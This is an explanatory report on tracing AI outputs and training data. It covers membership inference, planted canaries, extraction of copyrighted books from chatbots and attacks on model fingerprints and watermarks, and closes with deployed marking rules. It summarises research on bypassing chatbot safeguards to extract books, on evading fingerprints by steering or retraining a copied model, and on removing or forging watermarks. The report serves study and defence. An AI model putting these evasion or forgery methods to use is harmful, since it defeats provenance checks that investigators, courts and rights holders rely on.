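Changing the names removed most of text search's advantage. In 13 comparisons across three models and up to five gradient methods, BM25 found a larger share of the sources than the gradient method only once, though it ranked the first source higher four times. The model's factual answers changed the most when Jiao and colleagues removed the documents that the gradient methods picked and retrained the model. This is direct evidence of influence, though only on a small scale.

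A search that compares meaning instead of wording traces facts to their sources nearly as well as gradient methods do. On the 8-billion-parameter model, comparing the model's internal activity on a fact and on each document found 62.5% of the sources, against 62.6% for the best gradient method. The same comparison was far better at finding fewer than 100 harmful examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones. It scored 0.989 on that model, where 1 is perfect, and the best gradient method scored 0.627. The scores fell to 0.585 and 0.442 when the harmless examples included polite refusals of harmful requests. For choosing fine-tuning data, the two gradient methods took 11 times as much computation as picking examples at random and did slightly worse in all three subjects tested.

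In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) deliberately made it hard to find the document that supported an answer. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist and trained nine open models on them, so the answers to questions about these articles could hardly have come from anywhere else. For each article they wrote a decoy with the same topic, name and much of the wording, but without the facts needed to answer the questions. They asked each question plainly and in four disguised forms, for example inside a role-play or surrounded by irrelevant text.

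A method succeeded if it ranked the article, or a faithful rewording of it, in its top ten results. The best of eleven search methods, chosen separately for each model and form of question, succeeded 37.3% of the time. Adding evidence from the model's internal activity raised this to 42.3%, and a program trained for the task reached 52.2%. The trained program succeeded 77.2% of the time on plain questions but only 17.7% on indirect ones. It had learned from thousands of answers with known sources, which an outsider auditing a commercial model would not have.

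Li and colleagues tested no gradient methods, so their results can't show whether gradients would have outperformed text search. They claim only that a highly ranked document supports the answer, not that it caused it, and they advise against using the ranking to assign legal responsibility. For an investigator with the training data, it makes sense to start with text search, which needs little compute and finds documents with similar wording, and to use gradients or the model's internal activity when the wording differs.

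### Why membership inference falls short of proof

Authors who want to know whether a model was trained on their work usually don't have the training data. Membership inference is an attempt to find out from the model's behaviour. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) posed the problem for someone who can only query a model, and showed that classifiers trained through Google's and Amazon's online services could leak which records they had learned from. A common version of the test uses the model's loss. Models tend to fit the examples they trained on better than new ones, so an unusually low loss on a novel suggests that it was in the training set.

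The difficulty is to say what counts as unusual. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, treat the test as a statistical hypothesis test. Its false-positive rate is the chance of accusing a developer who did not use the work *x*:

$$\text{FPR}=P\big(\text{test accuses}\;\big|\;\text{model trained on } D\setminus\{x\}\big)$$

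Here *D* is *x* together with the rest of the developer's data. To measure this rate, the author would have to train many models on everything except the novel. An outsider doesn't know what the rest of the data was and couldn't afford the training.

Researchers have tried several substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues object to each:

- A newspaper could run the test on articles published after the model's training data ended, since the model can't have seen them. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model may find them harder for that reason alone.
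- It could use only articles from just before and just after the cutoff. Then the test says nothing about older articles. Developers' stated cutoff dates are also unreliable, and the developer may have last visited the newspaper's site months earlier.
- An author could compare the published text with unpublished drafts. But final versions differ from drafts in quality, and publication changes what other people write.

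They illustrate the last point with *Harry Potter*. Suppose J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained only on Wikipedia would still assign a far higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because Wikipedia is full of articles about the books. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had used the books themselves.

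Near-duplicates cause similar errors. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag items that resemble something in the training set but aren't in it. A developer's lawyer could show this in court by running the plaintiff's test on such items. The tests can show that a model has memorised a group of similar items, but they don't reliably show which of them it trained on.

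### Planting evidence before publication

The false-positive rate becomes easy to calculate if the author makes a random choice before publishing. A news site could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of each article. If it later suspects a model, it computes the model's loss on the number it used and on the other possible numbers, and sorts them. Suppose it accuses the developer only if its own number is among the *k* with the lowest loss, out of *N* possible numbers. Then:

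$$\text{FPR}\le\frac{k}{N}$$

The proof requires no knowledge of the model, because at most *k* numbers can occupy the first *k* places. If the developer didn't train on the article, the site's choice had nothing to do with the model, so its number had at most a *k*-in-*N* chance of landing there. With a billion possible numbers, the site's number would land in the top thousand by luck at most once in a million times. Zhang and colleagues also suggest sampling the alternatives when there are too many to check.

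A publisher can randomise ordinary text in the same way. Suppose it writes two equally good versions of one sentence in each of 20 articles, tosses a coin to decide which to print, and keeps the other secret. A model that has learned nothing from the articles should assign a higher probability to the printed version about half the time. The chance of it doing so for all 20 by luck is about one in a million. But readers quote sentences, and a model trained on the quotations would also assign higher probabilities to the printed versions. This is a milder form of the *Harry Potter* problem, because the wording did reach the model, though perhaps not from the publisher's site. A meaningless number is safer because nobody has a reason to repeat it.

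Planted strings don't help with works already in circulation. The test works only if the model has memorized the string, so a negative result doesn't prove that the work wasn't used. A developer who strips hidden text from web pages unintentionally removes the evidence. The publisher has to prove that it chose the string at random and before the training, for example by depositing a record with a third party. The test also needs the model's token probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

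Watermarked text can serve the same purpose. If a publisher uses a language model with a green-list watermark to write or rephrase its text, a model trained on that text picks up a slight preference for the green tokens. The publisher can then count green tokens in the suspect model's outputs and, because the key is random, calculate the false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier work detected such training with high confidence when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. That share is realistic for a model fine-tuned on a few thousand documents or distilled from a watermarked model, but 5% of OLMo's 4.6 trillion tokens is 230 billion, probably more than any publisher owns. A positive result also identifies only the key, so the publisher couldn't tell which of its articles the developer had used.

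### Getting the work back out

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce a work it was trained on. If a model writes out several hundred words of a novel that were not in the prompt, chance is not a plausible explanation, so the author doesn't need to know how a model trained without the novel would behave.

The clearest results concern books. As Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, recount, Cooper and colleagues tested 50 books on 17 open models in 2025 and found that some models had memorised entire books almost word for word. Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025, giving each only a short opening passage from a book. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that came out in the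 right order. For the first *Harry Potter* book, the best run from each model recovered the following shares:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised, and they reported the most successful run for each, so these figures don't describe books in general. Even with these choices, most experiments recovered 10% of the book or less. The settings also differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. All four models now have successors.

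Extraction can also fail when the work was in the training data. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o plot summaries of passages from 81 copyrighted books, and it never reproduced more than 26 words in a row. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on novels by other authors. The fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels worked about as well as fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's, but fine-tuning on machine-written stories had little effect. The fine-tuning data did not contain the reproduced books, so the models must have learned them earlier. A developer therefore can't show that a work was absent from the training data by showing that a chatbot doesn't recite it.

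The highest percentages should be interpreted cautiously because Liu and colleagues counted any match of at least five words and combined 100 attempts at each passage. When they fine-tuned models on Murakami and tested them on other authors, the matches covered 48.5% of a book on average. About three-quarters of this came from matches of five to nine words. Passages of more than 50 words are the convincing evidence, and they made up only 5.6% of the matched text, or roughly 3% of a book. The share was much higher for a few books. GPT-4o, for example, produced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of that length.

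Extracting even a long passage shows only that those words were in the training data, and they may have come from a review or a fan site. Ahmed and colleagues therefore limit their claim that whole books were in the training data to the four that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced almost completely. Liu and colleagues tried to identify the source by searching two collections of web text with more than 8 trillion tokens. About 61% of the extracted passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, were in neither collection. But 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or LibGen, two collections of pirated books. This is strong circumstantial evidence that the developers trained on complete copies, but it doesn't show where each developer got them.

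### From a work to one disputed output

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 200 consecutive words from a novel. Comparing the two texts proves copying, and if the words were not in the prompt or in a document the chatbot had looked up, they were almost certainly in the training data. The comparison does not establish whether the publisher's own edition influenced the output, since a second copy elsewhere in the data could have been enough. If the chatbot instead writes a new story in the novelist's style, an expert who extracts the whole novel from the same model has proved that the novel was in the training data, but not that the story copies it or would have been different without it.

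Extraction cannot be used to test for some works. The abuse survivor who alleges that xAI trained Grok on images of her abuse could not test the claim this way, because a successful test would create new abuse images. Membership inference might mistake similar images for hers, and it is too late to plant a marker in the images. The reliable test is to compare them with xAI's training files.

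## Experiments with adversaries who hide, forge or inflate a source

Most of the experiments so far measured errors that nobody was trying to cause. An adversary may have one of three aims. Someone who copies a model or makes illegal images wants to escape attribution. Someone who wants to harm a company, or discredit a real photograph, may make an item look like the work of a model that did not produce it. And a data supplier whose pay depends on measured influence may want more credit than its data deserves.

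An attacker who doesn't care about quality can easily escape attribution, for example by replacing a picture with a blank one. Researchers therefore limit how much an attack may reduce quality, or measure how much it does. They also vary how much the attacker knows about the detector, from nothing to everything. The most informative tests are adaptive: the attacker knows how the method works and designs the attack around it.

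### When the suspect controls the replies

A company that hosts a copied model and sells access to it controls everything the model's owner can see. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tested ten fingerprinting methods against such a host in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* In their tests, the owner can only send queries, while the host has the model's weights, knows how the fingerprinting method works and can alter any reply. The host doesn't know the owner's secret questions and has no other model of the same quality.

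The attacks exploited four weaknesses:

- Owners who plant secret answers usually check for the exact words, so the host can steer the model away from its preferred wording.
- A model is unusually certain of a planted answer. The host can intervene only when it sees such certainty, which spares most ordinary replies.
- Some methods use questions that look like gibberish, and the host can refuse to answer them.
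- One method teaches the model to watermark its answers on a single subject, such as health. The watermark leaks into other answers, from which the host can learn part of it and suppress it.

Nasery and colleagues measured the share of the owner's queries that no longer revealed the fingerprint after the attacks. It was 100% for eight of the ten methods, 94% for EditMF, which plants facts about invented novels, and 65% for the watermark. The attacks lowered the model's score on four standard tests by at most about a tenth, and often by much less.

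Some of these figures depend on how strictly the owner checks for a match. When the owner accepted the planted answer anywhere in the reply, instead of only at the start, the attack's success against Chain & Hash, the method with hashed questions, fell from 100% to 95%. With EditMF, the owner can also ask each question in four different wordings. The attack then succeeded about 95% of the time on a Qwen model and about 70% on a Llama model. The host adapted to the looser checks in these experiments, so the tests are a fair trial of that defence.

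Blocking 95% of the planted answers may not be enough for the host. The owner in the Chain & Hash test had 128 secret questions, so about six planted answers would still get through. Russinovich and colleagues measured an accidental-match rate below one in 1,000. At that rate, six or more matches would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests if the questions are independent. But looser checks also produce more accidental matches, because a short answer such as "Sure" appears in many ordinary replies. The owner would have to measure the accidental-match rate again under the looser rule before relying on six matches.

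Nasery and colleagues tested chatbots with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters and did not attack methods that compare models' weights. Altering only a model's replies would not defeat those methods if a court ordered the host to hand over the model.

### How much secrecy protects

*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes attacks that alter only a model's replies from those that change its weights. Hu and colleagues tested the second kind against LLMPrint, which identifies a model by its preferences between 300 pairs of words. Their attackers retrained copies of Llama 3 8B to change those preferences, with three levels of knowledge:

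| What the attacker knew | Share of copies that evaded detection |
|---|---|
| Every fingerprint question and word pair | 100% |
| The method, its settings and its opening instruction, but not the word pairs | 83% |
| Only the general idea | 3% |

Hu and colleagues describe these results as strong robustness, but evasion was rare only when the attacker knew very little. They consider the middle attacker's knowledge unrealistically generous, but they have published their code, and anyone who uses it with its standard settings gives an attacker most of that knowledge. The middle attacker made 300 fingerprint questions and trained the copy against them. Making that many took Hu and colleagues about 60 hours on one graphics card, which is little computation compared with training a model. They did not measure how much quality the retrained copies lost.

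LLMPrint did better against a host that refuses strange questions. A filter that rejects improbable text blocked 19% of its questions, and the rest still identified 92% to 94% of fine-tuned models. But the filter used a general threshold, and a host that tuned the threshold to LLMPrint's questions might block more.

Hiding only the test questions worked better for TrFP, a fingerprint based on a model's internal computations. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), the attacker knew the entire method, chose 200 questions, and trained a copy to differ from the original on them. The copy's similarity to the original on the examiner's private questions fell only slightly. Keeping the test questions secret helps if training on other questions has little effect on how the copy responds to the secret ones. LLMPrint apparently doesn't meet this condition, since retraining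 a model on one set of word pairs also changed its preferences between the words in other pairs.

### Altering the natural traces in images

In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez (2025) attacked 14 detectors that identify which generator made an image. The images were faces made by twelve generators, and the attacks could make only changes too small to see. One attacker had full access to the detector. Another knew only which generators were candidates, so it trained a substitute classifier on their images and attacked that, hoping the same changes would fool the real detector. The third, which knew the least, compressed, blurred or resized the image, or added noise.

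The table shows four of the methods. "Removal" means the detector no longer named the true generator, and "framing" means it named a wrong generator that the attacker had chosen at random.

| What the method examines | Accuracy without attack | Removal, full access | Removal, substitute | Removal, slight resizing | Framing, full access | Framing, substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features learned by a standard neural network | 98% | 100% | 78% | 49% | 99.6% | 6% |
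| Frequencies within small blocks | 95% | 100% | 93% | 81% | 99% | 14% |
| How quickly fine detail fades | 79% | 99% | 99.8% | 99% | 26% | 26% |
| Noise left after smoothing the image | 67% | 100% | 10% | 5% | 98% | 0.5% |

None of the 14 methods was both accurate and robust against every attacker. The most accurate one failed completely against an attacker with full access. The method based on leftover noise resisted the other attackers well but misidentified a third of the unaltered images.

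The figures for the substitute somewhat overstate an attacker's chance of success with a single image. Yao and Juarez tried six versions of each attack and counted a success if any of them worked, but an attacker who can't consult the detector wouldn't know which version to use. The tests also covered only small pictures of faces, and they predate the classifiers by Livne and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues.

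Framing is harder than removal because the attacker needs one particular wrong answer instead of any wrong answer. The difference disappears if there are only two candidates. If an examiner in the Tennessee case used a classifier that could output only "Grok" or "Stable Diffusion", anyone who disguised a Stable Diffusion image would also frame Grok, perhaps without meaning to.

### Removing and forging watermarks

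In theory, a patient attacker can remove any watermark if certain assumptions hold, but in practice attacks vary greatly in how well they work. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) tested six attacks on marked images. Of the two that rebuild the image with a generative model, one removed the mark from 2 of 186 images (1.1%) and the other from 334 of 500 (66.8%). All six attacks left traces that a detector could learn to recognise, so an examiner might discover that someone had tampered with an image, though not whose watermark it used to carry. Each detector was trained on examples of the attack it was meant to detect, so a new attack might go undetected.

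Watermarks can also be easy to remove. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) shows that adding a second watermark to an image can erase the first. A mark implanted in the image generator itself may be harder to remove. In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026), attackers who compressed the images had to lower image quality by more than 3 decibels to weaken the mark. A 3-decibel drop doubles the average squared error in the pixels.

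An attacker forges a watermark by copying a provider's mark onto something the provider's model did not make. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025), Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues did this with a single marked image and no knowledge of the watermarking model. The survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025) describes a related attack that produces an entirely new picture carrying the mark of an existing one. *Reject and Report* (2026) points out that ordinary detectors do not reveal that anyone is forging the mark, so the provider may not notice.

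Text watermarks can also be forged. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) tested attackers who had collected watermarked text from a provider that used a single key. In the worst case, the detector attributed 87% of the attackers' harmful texts to the provider.

### Why forgery is worse when a match is an accusation

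Suppose a watermark detector recognises 98% of a provider's images and wrongly flags one in a million other images. A match multiplies the odds that the provider's model made an image by 980,000. If people strip the mark from half of the provider's images, the detector recognises only 49% of them, but a match still multiplies the odds by 490,000. If forgers instead put the mark on one in 1,000 of the other images, the false-match rate rises to about one in 1,000, and a match multiplies the odds by only about 980.

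Forged marks probably do more damage in real disputes. Someone who wants to frame a provider will choose an image that causes outrage, so forgeries are probably more common among images that reach an investigator than among images in general. A forged mark can also make people dismiss a genuine photograph as AI-made.

Removing an identifying mark from an output mostly protects whoever is responsible for it, because an examiner can't use a missing mark to accuse anyone. But removal can also harm innocent parties if the examiner uses a classifier that always attributes the output to one of the candidates. In Yao and Juarez's tests, the detector attributed the image to the wrong generator after every successful removal. A platform would make a similar mistake if it treated a missing watermark as proof that a photograph is real.

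### Inflating a share of the credit

Some organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current model, each participant trains it on its own data and returns the changes, and the server averages them. The server can score each participant's contribution and use the scores to divide payments. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one participant could raise its own score.

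The experiments simulated ten participants training image classifiers and scored them with a version of the Shapley value. The attacker, the participant with the lowest score, added a few artificial images in categories missing from its own data. It adjusted these images so that its changes to the model resembled the model's recent progress. The attacker needed a ready-made image generator but no access to the other participants' data or the scoring program.

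On CIFAR-10, with one type of network, the attacker's share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8% and its rank from tenth to second. Across nine combinations of dataset and network, the attacker finished between second and seventh. Gao and colleagues say that the attack moved the attacker into the upper half, but it did so in only three of the nine combinations.

The shared model's accuracy rose in three combinations and fell in six. The changes ranged from a gain of 7.1 percentage points to a loss of 4.4. On average, accuracy fell by 0.7 points, so overall performance roughly held, though a loss of 4.4 points would matter in many applications.

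Whether the extra credit was undeserved depends on what the payment is for. A participant whose artificial images raise accuracy has arguably earned some of it if the payment is for improving the model, but submitting those images is fraud if the payment is for real patient records. The attacker's score also rose in all six cases where accuracy fell, so it did not depend only on how much the attacker helped.

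Two earlier attacks, Shadow and Outlier, inflate the value of individual training examples when one organisation holds all the data. Gao and colleagues adapted them to shared training. The adapted attacks raised the lowest-ranked participant to sixth and eighth place, while the new attack raised it to fourth. The new attack also worked against leave-one-out scoring.

The study tested one defence, which ignores changes that look unlike those of the other participants. It identified the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, compared with 10% for picking a participant at random. This is weak evidence about defences in general, because this one was designed to stop participants from damaging the model.

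The attack doesn't carry over directly to publishers whose pages a developer collects from the web, because they don't see the model after each round of training. They could still publish extra copies of their documents, which the ordinary Shapley value rewards.

### Defences against attackers who know them

*SPRINT* (Yao and Juarez, 2025) has the strongest result for a secret key. For each generator, the examiner uses the key to choose 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a small image. An attacker who guesses the key incorrectly prepares the attack against the wrong values. The examiner then trains a network to predict the chosen values from the whole image. Each network predicts best on images from the generator it was trained on, so the examiner names the generator whose network makes the smallest error.

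SPRINT identified the source of 99.2% of unaltered images from the same 12 generators. Attackers who knew the method but not the key succeeded at removal 0.5% of the time and at framing 0.1% of the time, even though they could make changes twice as large as before. Under the same test, the standard neural network in the earlier table failed at least 99% of the time against attackers with full access to it.

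A secret key is a problem in court because the other side must be able to examine the method. Revealing the key for a generator would let people forge its results. The examiner could then train a new network with a new key, as long as the generator was still available. Protection also drops sharply if an attacker learns a substantial fraction of the secret positions.

Yao and Juarez did not let attackers submit trial images to SPRINT's detector and learn from the results. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) suggests that this restriction matters. Its attackers could query the detector and always succeeded in removing or forging the watermark. The defence only forced them to make larger changes to the image. Public detectors give attackers this access, and Wang and colleagues note that a California law requires some providers to offer such detectors.

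Using several keys can make forgery harder. Aremu and colleagues mark each output with one of four keys, chosen at random, and accept an item as the provider's only if exactly one key detects a mark. A forger who imitates a collection of outputs tends to imitate the marks of all four keys at once, so the forgery is rejected. The success rate for forging harmful text fell from as much as 87% to as little as 1%, and in a preliminary test on images it fell from 100% to 2%. The attackers adapted to the defence but were "blind".

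The mathematical guarantee for blind attackers is much weaker than these results. It assumes that each key responds to a forgery independently and with the same probability *p*. The chance that exactly one of four keys responds is then:

$$4p(1-p)^3\le 0.42$$

The maximum occurs when *p* is one quarter, and collecting more samples cannot raise it. But a forger who copies the mark from a single image, as Souček and colleagues did, might copy only one key's mark and satisfy the rule. *Reject and Report* proposes a watermark that accounts for forgers who adapt and flags suspected forgeries, so that the provider can investigate or change its keys.

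In *Smudged Fingerprints*, Yao and Juarez also suggest combining independent signals, using a watermark where there is one and natural traces elsewhere, but they did not test this. The combination would help against removal but not against framing, because a forger could choose which signal to fake. Suppose a forger succeeds 50% of the time against the watermark and 6% of the time against the traces, independently. An examiner who accepts either signal would be fooled 53% of the time. Requiring both would cut that to 3%, but the examiner would then miss every image whose watermark someone had removed.

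| Method under attack | Attacker's access | Result | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten language-model fingerprints (Nasery and colleagues) | Weights and control of replies, but not the secret questions | Evasion on 100% of queries for eight methods, 94% and 65% for the others; sometimes less with looser checks | Up to about 10% of the model's test scores |
| LLMPrint (Hu and colleagues) | Everything; all but the word pairs; only the general idea | Evasion by 100%, 83% and 3% of copies | Retraining the copy; loss of quality not measured |
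| TrFP (*From Representations to Computational Trajectories*) | Weights and the full method, but not the private questions | Similarity to the original fell only slightly | Retraining the copy |
| Natural traces in images, 14 methods (Yao and Juarez) | Full access; a substitute classifier | Removal up to 100% with either; framing up to 99.8% and 26% | Changes too small to see |
| SPRINT (Yao and Juarez) | The method, but neither the key nor queries to the detector | Removal 0.5%, framing 0.1% | Slightly larger changes to the image |
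| Image watermarks (*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough*) | Marked images | Removal 1.1% and 66.8% for two attacks | Traces that a trained detector can find |
| Text watermark (Aremu and colleagues) | A collection of marked text | Forgery up to 87% with one key, as low as 1% with four | Collecting the text |
| Credit for training data (Gao and colleagues) | One of ten participants, who sees the shared model each round | Rise from last place to between second and seventh | Model accuracy changed by −4.4 to +7.1 points |

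## Marks and records in deployed AI systems

Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024, according to Every. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies that offer generative AI in the EU to mark their systems' output. Investigators should therefore find marks more often than before, though many outputs still lack them and some detectors are not publicly available.

### Claude's text watermark

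Anthropic disclosed its plan to watermark Claude's text on 10 August 2026 by updating a help-centre article, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), which Anthropic published four days later, identifies the method as a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's tournament scheme. Anthropic has not published its settings, so outsiders cannot calculate how much text a reliable match requires.

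By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models whose text carries the watermark, from the old Claude Opus 3 to the new Claude Fable 5.2. The model adds the watermark as it writes, so it appears in other companies' products that use Claude, including those that access it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

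Users cannot turn the watermark off, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out. But six of the older models may not mark their text reliably if a developer changes the temperature or a similar sampling setting from its default.

Anthropic warns that detection works poorly on short passages and that the mark is sparse in factual text and code, so a one-line threat or a few lines of stolen code would be hard to trace this way.

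The watermark can also appear on text that a person drafted. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude just to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could add an AI signature to them. When Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, nearly all the words remain the person's, and Anthropic expects that the corrections may be too few for the watermark to be detected. The risk is much higher in a translation, because Claude chooses every word.

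As a rough calculation, suppose Claude's mark were as strong as the green-list watermark in the trial by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, where about 80% of the tokens were green instead of the 50% expected by chance. If Claude replaced 50 tokens of a 1,000-token essay, it would add about 15 green tokens, for a *z* of about 1, too low to distinguish from chance. If it rewrote half the essay, *z* would be about 9.5, and if it translated the whole essay, *z* would be about 19.

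A student who wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it would get the same result as one who asked Claude to write it. Anthropic accepts that the mark cannot show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A university that allows students to translate their essays with Claude but forbids them from having Claude write them would need drafts or a conversation history to tell the two apart.

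The mark also contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. Providers could identify customers by giving each one a separate key, but Anthropic chose not to identify users. A match shows only that Claude was probably involved, which points to Anthropic as the developer.

### Marks on images, audio and video

Google marks text, photos, audio and video with SynthID, according to the United Nations University. In an image, SynthID is an invisible pattern in the picture itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that OpenAI partnered with Google in May 2026 to add SynthID to OpenAI's images.

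Many providers also attach signed metadata called Content Credentials. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) comes from the coalition that maintains the standard. It describes them as a way to find out where a file came from and whether anyone has altered key information about it. The process has three steps:

1. The software that makes the file writes a short record, for example that an AI system generated the image, and computes a hash of the file's contents.
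2. It signs the record and the hash with a private key.
3. A checking program recomputes the hash and verifies the signature against a certificate that names the signer.

If someone changes the picture but keeps the old record, the hashes no longer match, but if they delete the record, there is nothing left to check. Claude attaches Content Credentials to supported files, such as PNG and JPEG images, and any program that supports the standard can check them.

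OpenAI uses both metadata and watermarks because they fail in different ways. Metadata can hold more information, such as the date and the software used, but a screenshot removes it. A watermark usually holds less but stays with the pixels when they are copied. The Next Web reports that Google designed SynthID to persist through screenshots, resizing and compression.

An investigator needs to know how often marks survive on the platform that carried the disputed file, and can't infer this from what the marks were designed to survive. The investigator could measure the survival rate by sending 100 marked images through the same platform, downloading them and counting how many still have a readable mark. The test should cover each kind of mark separately, because a platform that strips all metadata might leave the watermark intact.

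### The European duty to mark

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and to make the content detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but a July amendment gives providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

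These dates matter when an investigator finds no mark, because an image that an older system produced in October 2026 may lawfully lack one. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* explains that providers also don't have to mark outputs that were already available before 2 August. The images in the Tennessee case date from 2025, so this law would not have required a mark on them even if the case had arisen in Europe.

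The act does not prescribe a technique. Independent experts wrote the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) to fill that gap. Companies that sign it promise the following:

- Files that can hold metadata, including images, videos and PDFs, generally get two marks: signed metadata and an invisible watermark.
- Plain text cannot hold metadata, so it gets only a watermark. Very short text is exempt, but text longer than 200 tokens must have one.
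- The provider offers a way to detect each kind of mark it uses.
- The provider tests its marks against ordinary changes, such as cropping, paraphrasing and printing and scanning, and against attacks that copy or remove them.

The Code sets no minimum survival rate or maximum false-match rate for marks. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories test their marks with their own methods, subject to review by the authorities. Compliance is therefore weak evidence that a particular match is correct, and an examiner still needs the measured error rates. The Code encourages signatories that run social networks to keep the metadata on files that people upload, but does not require it.

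Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance. As of 18 November, the Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the part on marking. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators. SpaceXAI and Stability AI, the two developers in the Tennessee case, had not signed. Moonshot and Zhipu, whose models produced text that detectors mistook for Claude's, had not signed either.

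A company that has not signed the Code must still obey Article 50 if it offers a system in the EU, but it has to show by other means that its marks are adequate. An investigator can't assume that such a company uses the Code's two layers or offers the same detectors.

The Code encourages signatories to record the system's name, the company and the time in the metadata, but leaves the exact model and version optional. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed their name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier in images, video and audio, or to embed a link to that information. It also requires a free detection tool, but does not cover text. A 2025 amendment set the Act's start date at 2 August 2026, the same day as the European rule.

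China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, combine labels that people can see or hear with hidden metadata that names the provider and gives the content a reference number. Platforms must look for that metadata and tell users when they find it. This requirement addresses a weakness of the European Code, under which a file may carry a mark that nobody checks for.

### Who can use the detectors

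A public detector lets anyone check a suspicious file, but it also gives attackers feedback that helps them remove or forge the mark.

The European Commission's Code requires public detectors, generally free, for images, audio and video that the public may see. OpenAI offers a page where anyone can check an image or audio file for its marks, and Anthropic has a free checker for Content Credentials on Claude's files.

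For plain text, signatories may restrict the detector to verified experts, because its results are less reliable and could mislead people. These experts include police, regulators, journalists, researchers, schools and civil society groups. Anthropic has taken this option. In August it promised a detector soon, and by early December it was running a private preview for such organisations and some business customers. Most people therefore still cannot test a text for Claude's watermark (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*).

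Restricting access to the detector may prevent careless accusations by people who misread a weak result. But it puts an accused pupil at a disadvantage if the school has access and the pupil does not. A fair procedure would at least give the pupil the exact text the school submitted, the detector's score, and its false-match rate on similar writing. It would also have an independent expert repeat the test.

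The Code would help with that by requiring the detector to provide, on request, a digitally signed result containing the time, an identifier for the detector and a hash of the submitted item. Anyone with the original item can then confirm that the result belongs to it and that nobody changed the result later, although the result may still be wrong.

Providers must also keep old marks readable so that they can still serve as evidence if a dispute reaches court. If a provider replaces its detector, the new one must recognise earlier marks. If it stops offering its own detector without a replacement, for example because the business closes, it must give the detector to the authorities.

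An investigator who doesn't know which company's system made a file may have to try many detectors. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make this easier, for example with a shared detection service or a public "signpost" in the file showing which detector to use. A signpost also reduces the risk of a false match, which grows with each extra detector tried.

### What a missing mark means

Failing to find a provider's mark is stronger evidence against its model when more of the provider's outputs still have a readable mark by the time they reach an investigator. Suppose other evidence gives a 50% probability that a provider's model made an image. If 99% of the provider's images still have a readable mark, finding none lowers that probability to about 1%. If only 40% do, it falls only to about 38%. The rate should cover all of the provider's outputs, including those from before it introduced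 the mark, unless the investigator knows when the item was made.

Even a reliable negative result from Anthropic's text detector rules out only Anthropic as the source. The detector cannot recognise another company's watermark, so it cannot confirm that a person wrote the text.

Openly released models are the largest gap in marking. The law firm Paul, Weiss says Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems rather than to the models inside them. A company that builds an image app on Stable Diffusion and offers it in the EU must therefore mark the app's pictures, even though another company made the model. But someone who downloads the model can run it privately without the code that adds the mark.

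The Code encourages developers to build watermarks into their models, which would help the companies that use the models. For open models, a warning in the documentation against tampering with metadata is enough to satisfy the Code, but it will not stop someone who makes illegal images and wants to remain anonymous.

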